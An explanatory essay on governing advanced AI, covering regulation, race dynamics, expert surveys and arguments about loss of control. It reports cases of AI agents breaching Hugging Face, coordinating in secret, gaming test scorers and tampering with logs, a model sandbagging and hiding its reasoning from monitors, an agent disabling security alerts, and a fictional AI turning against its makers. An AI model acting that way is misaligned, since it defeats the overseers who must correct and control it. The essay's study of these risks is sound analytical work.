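Supervising even a few companies is also hard. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China for years, but Chinese developers could still rent computing power on restricted chips through data centres in other countries. The Commerce Department addressed this loophole only on 16 November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also describes Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer. The department put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist in late November, after months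 of allegations that it had helped to provide restricted chips to China.

The expert's argument therefore holds for the first AGI, if scaling produces it, but it stops holding after a few years. The need for large scale gives governments time to prepare for a world with many developers, but they still have to prepare.

### What each route leaves to supervise

The other routes give regulators different people to watch and different things to measure.

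| Route | Whom to supervise | What to measure | Likely warning | Why one test could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models | A few developers, cloud firms and chip makers | Chips, electricity and training compute | Months or years, while companies build data centres | Later training and new tools can add abilities |
| A missing component | Any capable research group | How quickly systems learn unfamiliar tasks | Perhaps none | Existing tests may not cover what the new component does |
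| Learning through sensors and the internet | Operators as well as developers | Changes in behaviour since release | Long, if operators keep good logs | The system continues to learn |
| Self-improvement | The leading laboratories | AI's share of research and the pace of progress inside the company | Months, or less if progress accelerates | A successor may exist before testers finish |
| Many systems together | Marketplaces, platforms and the owners of agents | Messages, payments and the abilities of the whole group | A slow rise or a sudden jump | The members keep changing |

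Current laws suit the scaling route best. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and California's law on frontier models starts at 10²⁶. Fixed limits become outdated as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then three years after a limit is set, a developer could stay just under it and still match a model that would originally have needed 27 times as much compute. The EU can also designate smaller models on other grounds, such as their abilities or number of users, which is a sensible precaution.

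Compute limits would do little to control a missing component while researchers were still developing it. LeWorldModel, a small JEPA that LeCun helped develop, trained on one chip in a few hours, and a regulator can't inspect every experiment of that size. Francesca Rossi of IBM, who was also president of the AAAI, told The Millennium Project that audits should focus on how people use AI systems, partly because restrictions on research could hold back work on alignment. This is practical for most risks, but it assumes that harm begins when somebody puts the system to use. In 2026, however, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported incidents in which test versions of their models got into other organisations' online platforms.

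Self-improvement makes what happens inside a company even more important, because the company could use its best model for months before releasing it. The few laboratories with the most compute are the obvious candidates for supervision and are easy to find, but getting their data is hard. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic are the closest thing so far to this kind of inspection, and Anthropic decided what the public could read. Lau and colleagues report that Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, is rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act to require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement.

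Goertzel thinks continuous auditing of systems that keep learning is a manageable technical problem, and his company TrueAGI is working on it. He is probably right that software can detect changes in a system's behaviour. But somebody still has to decide whether a change is dangerous, and a city that relies on the system may be unwilling to switch it off while people decide.

Groups of agents are the hardest to supervise, because no single developer makes the whole. Stuart Russell has proposed building computer hardware that will not run any code that "is not certifiably safe", which would cover these groups along with everything else. Nobody yet knows how to certify a large neural network, and older chips would keep working for years. His proposal also shows how far control might have to reach. Goertzel expects AGI to need fewer and fewer computers as algorithms improve, and said in the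 study that controlling it worldwide would take "1984-style" enforcement. The retired OECD expert accepted something close to this, including a right to invade a country that was building a "doomsday device". Both positions are extreme, but they follow from the fact that governments have to watch more ordinary activity to prevent a dangerous system when that system needs less equipment.

### Six ways governance can fail

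People use "badly governed" for nearly opposite complaints, and a cure for one can cause another.

Without rules, each developer decides how much danger everyone else must accept, which makes accidents and criminal misuse more likely. Rules without enforcement can be almost as bad, because careful companies pay to comply while careless ones ignore the rules. That makes loss of control more likely, since the developer that tests least reaches the most powerful systems first.

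Rules can also come too late. A law that limits how much a government may delegate to AI is easy to pass before ministries depend on the technology and very hard afterwards, so delay makes gradual disempowerment more likely. With self-improvement, a delay of a few months could be too long.

A regulator can enforce a timely rule that is aimed at the wrong thing. If officials check only models above a compute threshold, they could miss a dangerous network of smaller agents and tell the public that everything is under control. Loss of control then becomes more likely because nobody is monitoring that network.

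Oversight fails in a different way when it is secret or captured. An overseer is captured when it serves the companies or officials it is supposed to restrain. Secrecy makes capture hard to notice, and the two together make it easier for a small group to use AI to gain or keep power. In a mild example, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that a US government framework for testing leading models, finished in August, was still unpublished. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed list of tests could help an attacker. But without even an outline, outsiders can't tell whether the tests are any good.

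Excessive control means restricting people more than the danger justifies. It increases the risk that benefits will be lost and that those in control will abuse their power.

### Why developers race

Enforcement is especially important because developers compete. Suppose companies A and B are each deciding whether to spend six months on safety tests or skip them. Higher numbers are better for the company concerned.

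| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A rushes** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by rushing whatever B does. Rushing gets A 4 rather than 3 if B tests, and 2 rather than 1 if B rushes. The same is true for B, so both rush and each gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had tested. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and neither company has to be reckless or ill-intentioned for it to happen.

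The numbers don't include a disaster that would hurt both companies. Russell argued in the 2023 study that there is no benefit to winning the race unless safety is assured everywhere. Suppose a disaster would reduce each company's payoff by 20, and one company rushing creates a 10% chance of it. A company that rushes while its rival tests can then expect 4 − 2 = 2, less than the 3 it would get by testing. So if A trusts B to test, A should test too.

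That trust is fragile. If B is already rushing, and A's rushing too would raise the chance of disaster only from 10% to 12%, A gets 1 − 2 = −1 by testing and 2 − 2.4 = −0.4 by rushing. A therefore rushes, even though it takes the danger seriously. Opinions about the danger matter just as much. With these numbers, a company gains by rushing against a careful rival if it puts the chance of disaster from its own rushing below 5%. This is a good reason to put a shared body of evidence about the risk first among the steps towards an agreement, as the retired OECD expert did.

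Verification can help even if nobody can impose a fine. In the first table's game, inspectors might have a probability d of catching a cheat early enough for the other company to start rushing too. A company that cheats would then get 2 with probability d and 4 otherwise, or 4 − 2d on average. That is less than 3 if d is above one half. Adding a fine worth 2 lowers the threshold to one quarter.

The same reasoning applies roughly to countries. An anonymous respondent from the Russian Academy of Science thought serious global cooperation was impossible because the United States and China would do anything to keep the lead. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, replied in effect that countries signed nuclear treaties in the middle of the Cold War. Those treaties are a fair precedent for cooperation between enemies, but the two sides could verify them by counting missiles. Inspectors can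 count AI chips too, and Nvidia has announced that it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. But a chip's location does not reveal what it is calculating, and an inspector could easily miss a new algorithm. Verification is therefore most promising if AGI needs large-scale computing.

It also depends on the other side having time to respond. If self-improvement let a cheating party gain a decisive lead within weeks, detecting the cheating in the third month would be of little use.

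### Rules and promises in December 2026

The European Union has the strongest legal powers over general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers, test their models and fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. These powers cover models that companies offer in the EU, so they could largely fail to cover a system that a company uses only internally and outside the EU, which is a serious gap if AGI comes from self-improvement.

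In the United States, the binding rules come mostly from states. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar purpose. Both laws require companies to explain how they will handle catastrophic risks, but neither requires them to get official approval before training a model.

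The federal government has preferred voluntary measures. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess leading models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the order gave the government no authority to block a launch. The administration also circulated a draft order for a self-regulatory organisation of AI companies, but the plan stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

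Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on 29 September, directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". It uses the existing legal definition of AI, so the term does not mean systems that outperform large organisations of people. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order places no obligations on companies and has no penalties. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition. Only Congress can adopt that definition, but doing so could eventually change which products existing laws cover.

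The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed the same day, matters more. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia promised four layers of checks: controls that monitor models during training and use, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Monitoring during training improves on testing only before release. But the accord is voluntary, and each company will choose and pay its own auditor. Arnold & Porter points out that regulators might treat a broken promise as a deceptive business practice, so the accord could have some legal force.

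On 3 December the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors will therefore start work a month before the standards are due.

A group of senior officials called the Super Intelligence Force oversees this work. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that its leaders warned companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents, but that the group did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting. The group's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Hindustan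 Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the group will consider whether to make reporting compulsory, and that its report will also cover the consequences of excessive regulation. A separate Justice Department task force focuses mainly on prosecuting people who misuse AI, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

Congress may go further. Democrats won both houses in November, and Trahan's version of the FRONTIER Act would override only weaker state laws. Trump could veto such a bill, though, and neither majority is large enough to overrule him.

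There is less governance between countries. Axios reported in September that the United States and China had agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with another exchange due by November. The channel could stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not limit what either may build, and neither has agreed to inspections.

### What happened when OpenAI paused

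In 2023 Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argued for a six-month pause partly because it would show whether AI companies were able to pause at all. OpenAI partly answered that question in September 2026, when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was not good enough at staying within its authorised limits or at telling users what work it had done. According to Bloomberg (2026), OpenAI also briefly stopped training its most capable systems and resumed after cutting off their internet access. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November.

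So a leading company can stop, at least for a few weeks and after embarrassing incidents of its own. The new safeguard is also concrete. But OpenAI decided for itself when the problem was solved, and the GPT-6.2 models tend to leave known obstacles out of their reports, which is close to one of the faults that made OpenAI hold back GPT-6.1.

OpenAI was under considerable commercial pressure. Anthropic had the top-ranked model and was days away from selling shares to the public, and OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Nobody can show that OpenAI lost the lead because of the pause, but a company in that position has an obvious reason to keep its next pause short unless its rivals also stop.

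### The Millennium Project's survey, scenarios and UN panel

The second phase of The Millennium Project's study asked what a worldwide system of rules should contain. It ran online from 15 November to 31 December 2023, and participants could return to read other people's comments and revise their answers. The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) reports that 229 of the 338 people who signed in answered at least one question, so the usual figure of 335 participants overstates the response.

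They rated five ways of governing AGI.

| Model | Share who rated its effectiveness high or very high |
|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies and others, assisted by narrow AI systems that carry out the rules | 51% |
| A UN agency for AGI that shares some of its work with existing agencies | 47% |
| AGI that emerges from many developers and that nobody owns | 45% |
| The most powerful chips in a few internationally supervised centres, with equal access for treaty members | 42% |
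| A UN agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 41% |

These results do not show support for any of the five models. The organisation recruited participants through its own network, and with at most 229 answers to each question, differences of a few points mean little. The third and fourth models got almost the same rating, although one lets development spread as widely as possible and the other gathers the chips into a few places. Supervised computing centres would be a strong form of control if AGI needs scale but a weak one if it doesn't, so people who disagree about the route have good reason to disagree about that model.

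Participants agreed more about individual rules. When they rated design features for a UN licensing system, 70% gave a score of 9 or 10 to an off switch that people or software could use when an AGI broke its operating rules. Only 29% gave a score that high to continuous auditing through software built into the AGI, although the report still recommends it. One participant objected that such software would do little to stop people who ignore the law. Another warned that attackers could misuse an off switch, or that turning off an AGI could do damage, for example if it ran a city's water supply.

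The survey's questions about licensing and rules covered only nonmilitary AGI. That made the survey easier to answer but left out the systems that governments would be least willing to let inspectors examine.

For the third phase, Ben Goertzel, Mariana Todorova, David Wood, José Cordeiro and Jerome Glenn each wrote a scenario of how AGI governance might turn out by 2035, ranging from failure to success. The Millennium Project describes the scenarios as in peer review. Such scenarios can help identify where a plan might fail, but they are not evidence of which future is likelier. Goertzel also has a stake in one of the answers, because the survey named his SingularityNET as an example of AGI that nobody owns.

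Glenn also chaired an expert panel on AGI for the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a group of the Assembly's former presidents. The panel's members included Bengio, Russell, Tallinn and Lan Xue of China, all serving in a personal capacity. In 2025 the panel recommended an observatory to give early warning of AGI, a system of international certification, a UN convention, and a study of whether to create a UN agency. The observatory would be useful whichever route leads to AGI, and countries could set it up without first agreeing on limits. Certification would be much harder, because on most of the routes in the table, a system that passes a test today may be different next month.

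## The outcome in which people lose control of AI systems

People lose control of AI systems when they can no longer correct, restrain or shut them down. Off switches, audits and certificates exist to prevent this. If an agent breaks its limits for a few days but its developer can still turn it off, control has not been lost. Many people who fear loss of control expect it to end in human extinction, though it would not necessarily do so.

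The argument that it could happen has four premises:

1. Developers build a system, or a group of systems, that is more capable than the people overseeing it.
2. The system's goals differ from what those people intend.
3. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that has plenty of resources and that nobody switches off.
4. People fail to correct the system before it can resist correction.

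The argument does not require the system to be conscious or to hate anyone. Most critics accept some of its premises and reject one or two.

### Why almost any goal favours staying on

Stuart Russell's usual example is a robot told to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop people switching it off, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. Staying on is an instrumental goal, one that a system pursues because it helps achieve another goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro described several such goals in 2008, including self-protection and acquiring resources.

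A small calculation shows why the claim also applies to goals that don't involve coffee. Suppose a system can end up in five situations, one of which is being off, and can reach the other four only by staying on. If nobody knows anything about its goal, each situation is equally likely to be the one it ranks highest, so it prefers to stay on in four cases out of five. With 99 alternatives to being off, that rises to 99 cases out of 100. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a much more general version of this result in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021).

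The proof applies to perfect planners and treats their goals as if they were drawn at random. Developers don't choose goals that way, and a model trained to finish a task and stop may rank stopping highest. Turner has since cautioned against applying the theorem to trained networks. Avoiding shutdown would be useful for most goals, but a particular system may never work this out or act on it.

Russell's remedy is to build machines that are unsure what people want. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues considered a robot that can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or let a person decide. U is the plan's value to the person, which the robot does not know. If the person always decides correctly, then:

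E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

E means the average over what the robot considers possible. The left side is the value of letting the person decide, because the person allows good plans and stops bad ones. The right side is the best the robot can do alone.

For example, suppose the robot estimates that a plan has a 60% chance of gaining 10 points and a 40% chance of losing 10. Acting alone is worth 6 − 4 = 2 points on average, and letting the person decide is worth 6, so the robot has a reason to leave the off switch alone. If it is 99% sure that the plan is good, acting alone is worth 9.8 and asking is worth 9.9, so the advantage almost disappears. If the person also makes the wrong decision 5% of the time, asking is worth only 9.4, and the robot does better by ignoring the person. The remedy is weakest when a machine is very confident and its overseers make mistakes, and this is roughly the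 situation people worry about.

### Where the wrong goals would come from

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. They argue that companies grow AI systems instead of designing them, and that training rewards what a system does without determining why it does it. They compare this with evolution, which favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food. People ended up with a taste for sweetness, which they now satisfy with sweeteners that contain almost no energy.

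The comparison shows that a training process can produce a goal its designer did not choose, but not how often this will happen. In *AI is easy to control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject the premise that goals will differ dangerously. They argue that developers have far more control than evolution had, because they can adjust every parameter of a network, see everything it calculates and test it as often as they like. Chatbots mostly do what users ask, which fits this view. However, nobody can reliably read a goal from billions of parameters, so developers still have to judge a system mainly by what it does.

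*How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, a hypothetical story by Holden Karnofsky published on Cold Takes, describes how a fall in incidents could mislead AI companies. In the story, companies catch their systems faking data and stealing money, and train them to stop. Incidents become rare, but the training also reinforces the behaviour of systems that have only learned not to get caught, so incidents would fall whether or not the systems had become honest. Karnofsky compares such a system to Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who seemed unusually clean while he was doping. He adds that good behaviour under supervision does not show how a system would behave once it had power over its supervisors, which nobody can test safely.

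Russell told The Millennium Project in 2023 that without the right design there was "no possibility that we would retain decision authority" in the world, and that human survival would then be in doubt. He was referring to machines that act more effectively in the real world than people do, which he thought were probably decades away.

Yoshua Bengio's argument relies less on certainty. In the same study, he saw a significant probability that superhuman AI was only a few years away and would outpace efforts to understand the risks and build safeguards. In 2025 he told The Wall Street Journal that even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. This position is much easier to defend than Yudkowsky and Soares's because it holds even if their account of training is only possibly right. But it does not settle how much people should give up to remove a 1% risk.

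Yudkowsky also gave The Millennium Project 17 reasons why AGI would be more serious than nuclear weapons. Two of the better ones concern copying and prediction. A company can copy a trained model immediately, while a country that has built one bomb can't immediately deploy 100,000 more. Physicists can also calculate a bomb's power before anyone sets it off, but a company often discovers what a model can do only by testing it.

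### What LeCun and Domingos reply

Yann LeCun rejects the premise that capable systems will seek resources and resist shutdown. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people want to survive and dominate because evolution gave them those drives. In their view, intelligence alone does not produce such drives, so a machine would have them only if engineers put them in. In a public exchange with Russell that year, LeCun added that only a very foolish developer would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended goal without safeguards.

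LeCun is right that intelligence does not imply a desire for power, but Russell's example of the coffee robot does not assume such a desire. LeCun's reply about safeguards is stronger, if developers can write good ones. In his design, a system chooses actions by minimising a cost, and engineers could add a large cost for harming people. Today's language-model agents have no equivalent place to add such a rule. Their developers rely on training, instructions and outside restrictions, all of which failed at times in 2026.

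LeCun has also suggested using well-behaved AI to stop dangerous AI. Yudkowsky answers that very capable AIs might cooperate with one another and exclude people. In the prisoner's dilemma, two programs that can read each other's code can each cooperate on the condition that it can prove the other will too, which people can't do because they have no code to show. This result applies to small programs, and nobody can prove anything similar about a large neural network. The possibility of such cooperation is still a reason to check whether one AI will report another.

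Pedro Domingos doubts that the highly capable system in the first premise is the main danger. He wrote in *The Master Algorithm* (2015) that the real problem with computers is that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world".

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a case in which a user asked an agent not to send messages on Slack. The agent decided that this covered notifications from security monitoring and disabled the alerts. A more competent assistant would have understood the request.

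Domingos's objection is a good reason to pay attention to ordinary failures, which are far more common than dramatic ones. But it does not justify expecting that making AI systems more capable will solve the problem. A more capable system will misunderstand people less often, but it will also be better at pursuing a goal they did not intend.

### When a mistake leaves no time to correct it

Engineers usually make a technology safer by learning from its failures, but this works only if they can fix one version before the next makes their findings obsolete. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues (2025), describes a transition too fast for them to do that.

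In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its AI research. By September 2027 it has 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4 running at roughly 50 times the speed of human thought, so each copy does a year of work in a week. Its researchers then find evidence that Agent-4 is working against them. A committee has to decide whether to stop using it, with a Chinese project close behind.

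In the race ending, the committee continues with Agent-4 after quick fixes. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's aims instead of the company's. Agent-5 is so useful and persuasive that the government comes to depend on it, and with new robot factories, AI soon no longer needs human workers. In 2030 the AI kills almost everyone. In the alternative ending, the committee slows down, researchers return to models whose reasoning they can follow, and a small group of people keeps control of AI.

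The race ending is an invented scenario, not evidence that events will go this way. It requires research to accelerate enormously, the model to be misaligned, and the committee to take the gamble. Changing any one of these could change the ending.

The scenario is more useful for thinking about delay. Suppose investigators need three months to find out why a model misbehaved. If research proceeds 50 times as fast as it used to, the field will make what used to be 12.5 years of progress in that time, and the company will have replaced the model many times. If research proceeds only twice as fast, which is closer to METR's estimate for Anthropic, the field will make what used to be six months of progress, and correction would be difficult but still possible.

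### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Hugging Face caught and contained the attack and announced it on 16 July, but did not yet know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models had carried out the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

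OpenAI had been testing several models on cybersecurity problems, with weaker safeguards than usual. OpenAI says the main one was an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company also failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the breach.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes a hack that the agents coordinated over several days on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be working in isolation, used the board, and about 700 joined the attack. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026)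 reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI initially said they were acting "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem" (Fortune, 2026). They seemed at first to be looking for the answers, but the investigators concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked. Greenblatt (2026) says that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. Some of these efforts involved trying to tamper with logs.

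This is good evidence for limited forms of two of the four premises. The agents pursued a high score when their developers wanted honest solutions, so their goals differed. Communicating, gaining access and hiding evidence were instrumental goals, because they helped with the score. But a high score on one test is a small and temporary goal. The agents could have done all of this without wanting to survive or hold power after the test.

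Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the attack "a major warning shot" in a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence and thought it might be the last one people get. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own technical report, was more reassuring. He told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and that it behaved somewhat cautiously. Both views can be right, because an agent can do serious damage without intending to.

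In July, Anthropic disclosed similar incidents in which its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during badly configured security tests, some as early as April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). It disclosed a fourth in September. These incidents are clearer evidence of poor containment than of wrong goals, because a model told to attack a practice target may mistake a real system for it.

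It is harder to establish why OpenAI's models behaved as they did. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to be able to run the models involved, recreate similar situations, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples. They could also remove some of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. Without such work, a company may correct what its agents did but leave the cause in place.

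### Models that recognise a test

A developer can correct a system only if tests reveal what is wrong with it. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes flaws harder to detect. OpenAI uses a broader term, "metagaming", for a model's reasoning about oversight or grading. OpenAI notes that metagaming is harmless in itself, but that a model must do it to get around safeguards that depend on monitoring or training.

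Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports, citing the system card, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that the new model held back on some biology tests, deliberately or not. One outside evaluator found large improvements where OpenAI found little, which fits his suspicion, but they used different tests, which could also explain the gap.

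In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI reports a study in which models that often engaged in metagaming respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This is surprising, because one would expect a model to behave better when it knows that someone is watching. It may be partly because the models took warnings in the tests for obstacles that a clever solver should get past. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests could still rank models even though they gave the wrong rates.

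Even a low failure rate matters because companies run so many tasks. If a model makes no serious mistakes in 1,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At a million tasks a day, that would mean up to about 3,000 failures daily. This estimate assumes that the tests resemble real work. OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, saying that observing no failures did not establish reliability in other settings.

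Cheating can also prevent evaluators from reliably measuring a model's abilities. METR estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, or over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither estimate reliable, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. In a simulation based on OpenAI employees' coding tasks, the model did something in about one in 400 tasks that a reasonable user would strongly object to.

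Newer results are better. The testing company Gray Swan found that GPT-6.2 Astra exploited gaps in the scoring 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. The rate was 4.1% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5, 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7. A model that recognises these scenarios could score well without being equally honest elsewhere. Even so, the large differences between companies suggest that greater capability does not inevitably lead to cheating, since one of the most capable models cheated least.

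Developers also use monitors, usually other AI models, to read an agent's written reasoning and watch its actions. Monitors work less well if the agent leaves its real plans out of the reasoning. GPT-6 Astra was more likely than earlier models to conceal its reasoning, though it could not yet do so consistently on complicated problems, according to the Reuters story in FBC News' *OpenAI unveils Astra AI model with improved speed, new concerns*. According to the GPT-6.2 card, the new Astra was even better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. Mowshowitz thinks monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, but he expects the reasoning to lose most of its value as evidence.

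So OpenAI's models cheat less while becoming harder to monitor. Either better training or the kind of concealment in Karnofsky's story would explain the fall in cheating. Better training is the simpler explanation for now, because monitors of actions still work and developers can compare how models behave in tests and in real use. This will be harder to be sure of if the monitors keep getting weaker.

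The worry is greatest when models do AI research. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, the GPT-6.2 card describes how a model could alter test results or supply bad training data in work that looked ordinary. The damage might appear only in a later model. Infobae reports that OpenAI has responded with Control Room, a central system that can monitor and stop its models' tasks. The ability to stop tasks is useful only if a person or program recognises when to use it.

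### What a lasting loss of control would take

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on computers that OpenAI controlled, so the company could cut them off once it knew what they were doing. To escape control permanently, a system would have to keep running after its developer shut it down, probably by copying itself to other computers. It would need a steady supply of computing power, and either money or stolen access to obtain that power. It would also have to hide from or defeat the companies and governments trying to remove it for years. Finally, it would need a goal that gave it a reason to do all this after its original task had ended.

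In the 2026 incidents, agents cooperated, evaded restrictions and entered outside systems. These are parts of the first stage, but the incidents did not show the rest. GPT-6.2 Astra also failed to break into any fully protected target in tests by the security firm Irregular, and left the 15 hardest challenges unsolved, according to Infobae. But the time it took to identify the agents is worrying, because a more capable system could use such a delay to establish itself elsewhere. Hugging Face contained an attack without knowing where it came from.

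The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts helped to write, judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control, although they were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. It appeared in February, before the Hugging Face attack. The judgement still looks right for lasting loss of control, but systems are now closer to having those capabilities, particularly in cybersecurity.

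### How likely experts think extinction is

The Millennium Project's 2023 study quotes a claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction from AI. The figure comes from a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, but the popular version of the claim leaves out much of the detail.

AI Impacts contacted about 4,270 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 738 responded, and only 162 answered a question about how likely "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" was to cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 10%, so about half of the 162 gave at least that figure. This does not establish that half of all AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction, because the question also covered disempowerment and about 80 people cannot represent half of the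 field.

A larger survey supported part of the claim. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly severe outcome.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 162 AI researchers, 2022 | Extinction or severe disempowerment because people cannot control AI | 10% |
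| 661 AI researchers, 2023 | The same | 10% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI for any reason | 5% |
| 655 AI researchers, 2023 | The same, within 100 years | 5% |
| AI experts in a 2022 forecasting tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |

The researchers' answers are inconsistent as a group. The median probability they gave for a catastrophe caused by failing to control AI was higher than the one for a catastrophe caused by AI in any way, even though the second includes the first. Different people answered each question, but the samples are large enough to suggest that mentioning loss of control led people to give higher estimates. About 85% of the researchers contacted in 2023 did not respond, and those who did may have been unusually interested in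 the subject.

Superforecasters are people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament, which encouraged them and the experts to read and challenge one another's arguments. The two groups' final forecasts still differed by almost a factor of eight. Superforecasters have a better record on short-term questions, but nobody has a record of predicting events like this one, and the superforecasters made their forecasts before ChatGPT was released.

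Some of the disagreement comes from multiplying several uncertain steps. If each of the four premises has a 90% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance of losing control is 66%. At 50% each it is 6%, and at 20% each it is 0.16%. Joseph Carlsmith used six steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) and estimated roughly 5% by 2070, which he later raised to more than 10%. This method makes it easier to find where people disagree, but the figure can be too low if someone treats the steps as independent when one cause, such as a very fast transition, would make several of them more likely.

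## The outcomes in which people use AI against other people

An AI system that does exactly what its user wants can still do great harm, because the user may want to hurt or dominate other people. Better alignment with users does not remove this danger and could give an attacker a more reliable tool. Small groups could use AI to attack the public, leaders could use it to seize power, and states could go to war over who gets the most capable systems.

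### What AI adds to an attack

Language models do very well on written tests of laboratory biology, sometimes better than experts. This raises the fear that someone without training could use one as a tutor to make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the models help beginners in a real laboratory.

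The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could search the internet but not use language models. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that resembled the stages of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

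Very few people finished the three core tasks, and AI made no clear difference. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Those with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), though chance could explain that difference. They also tended to get further before failing. Combining the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

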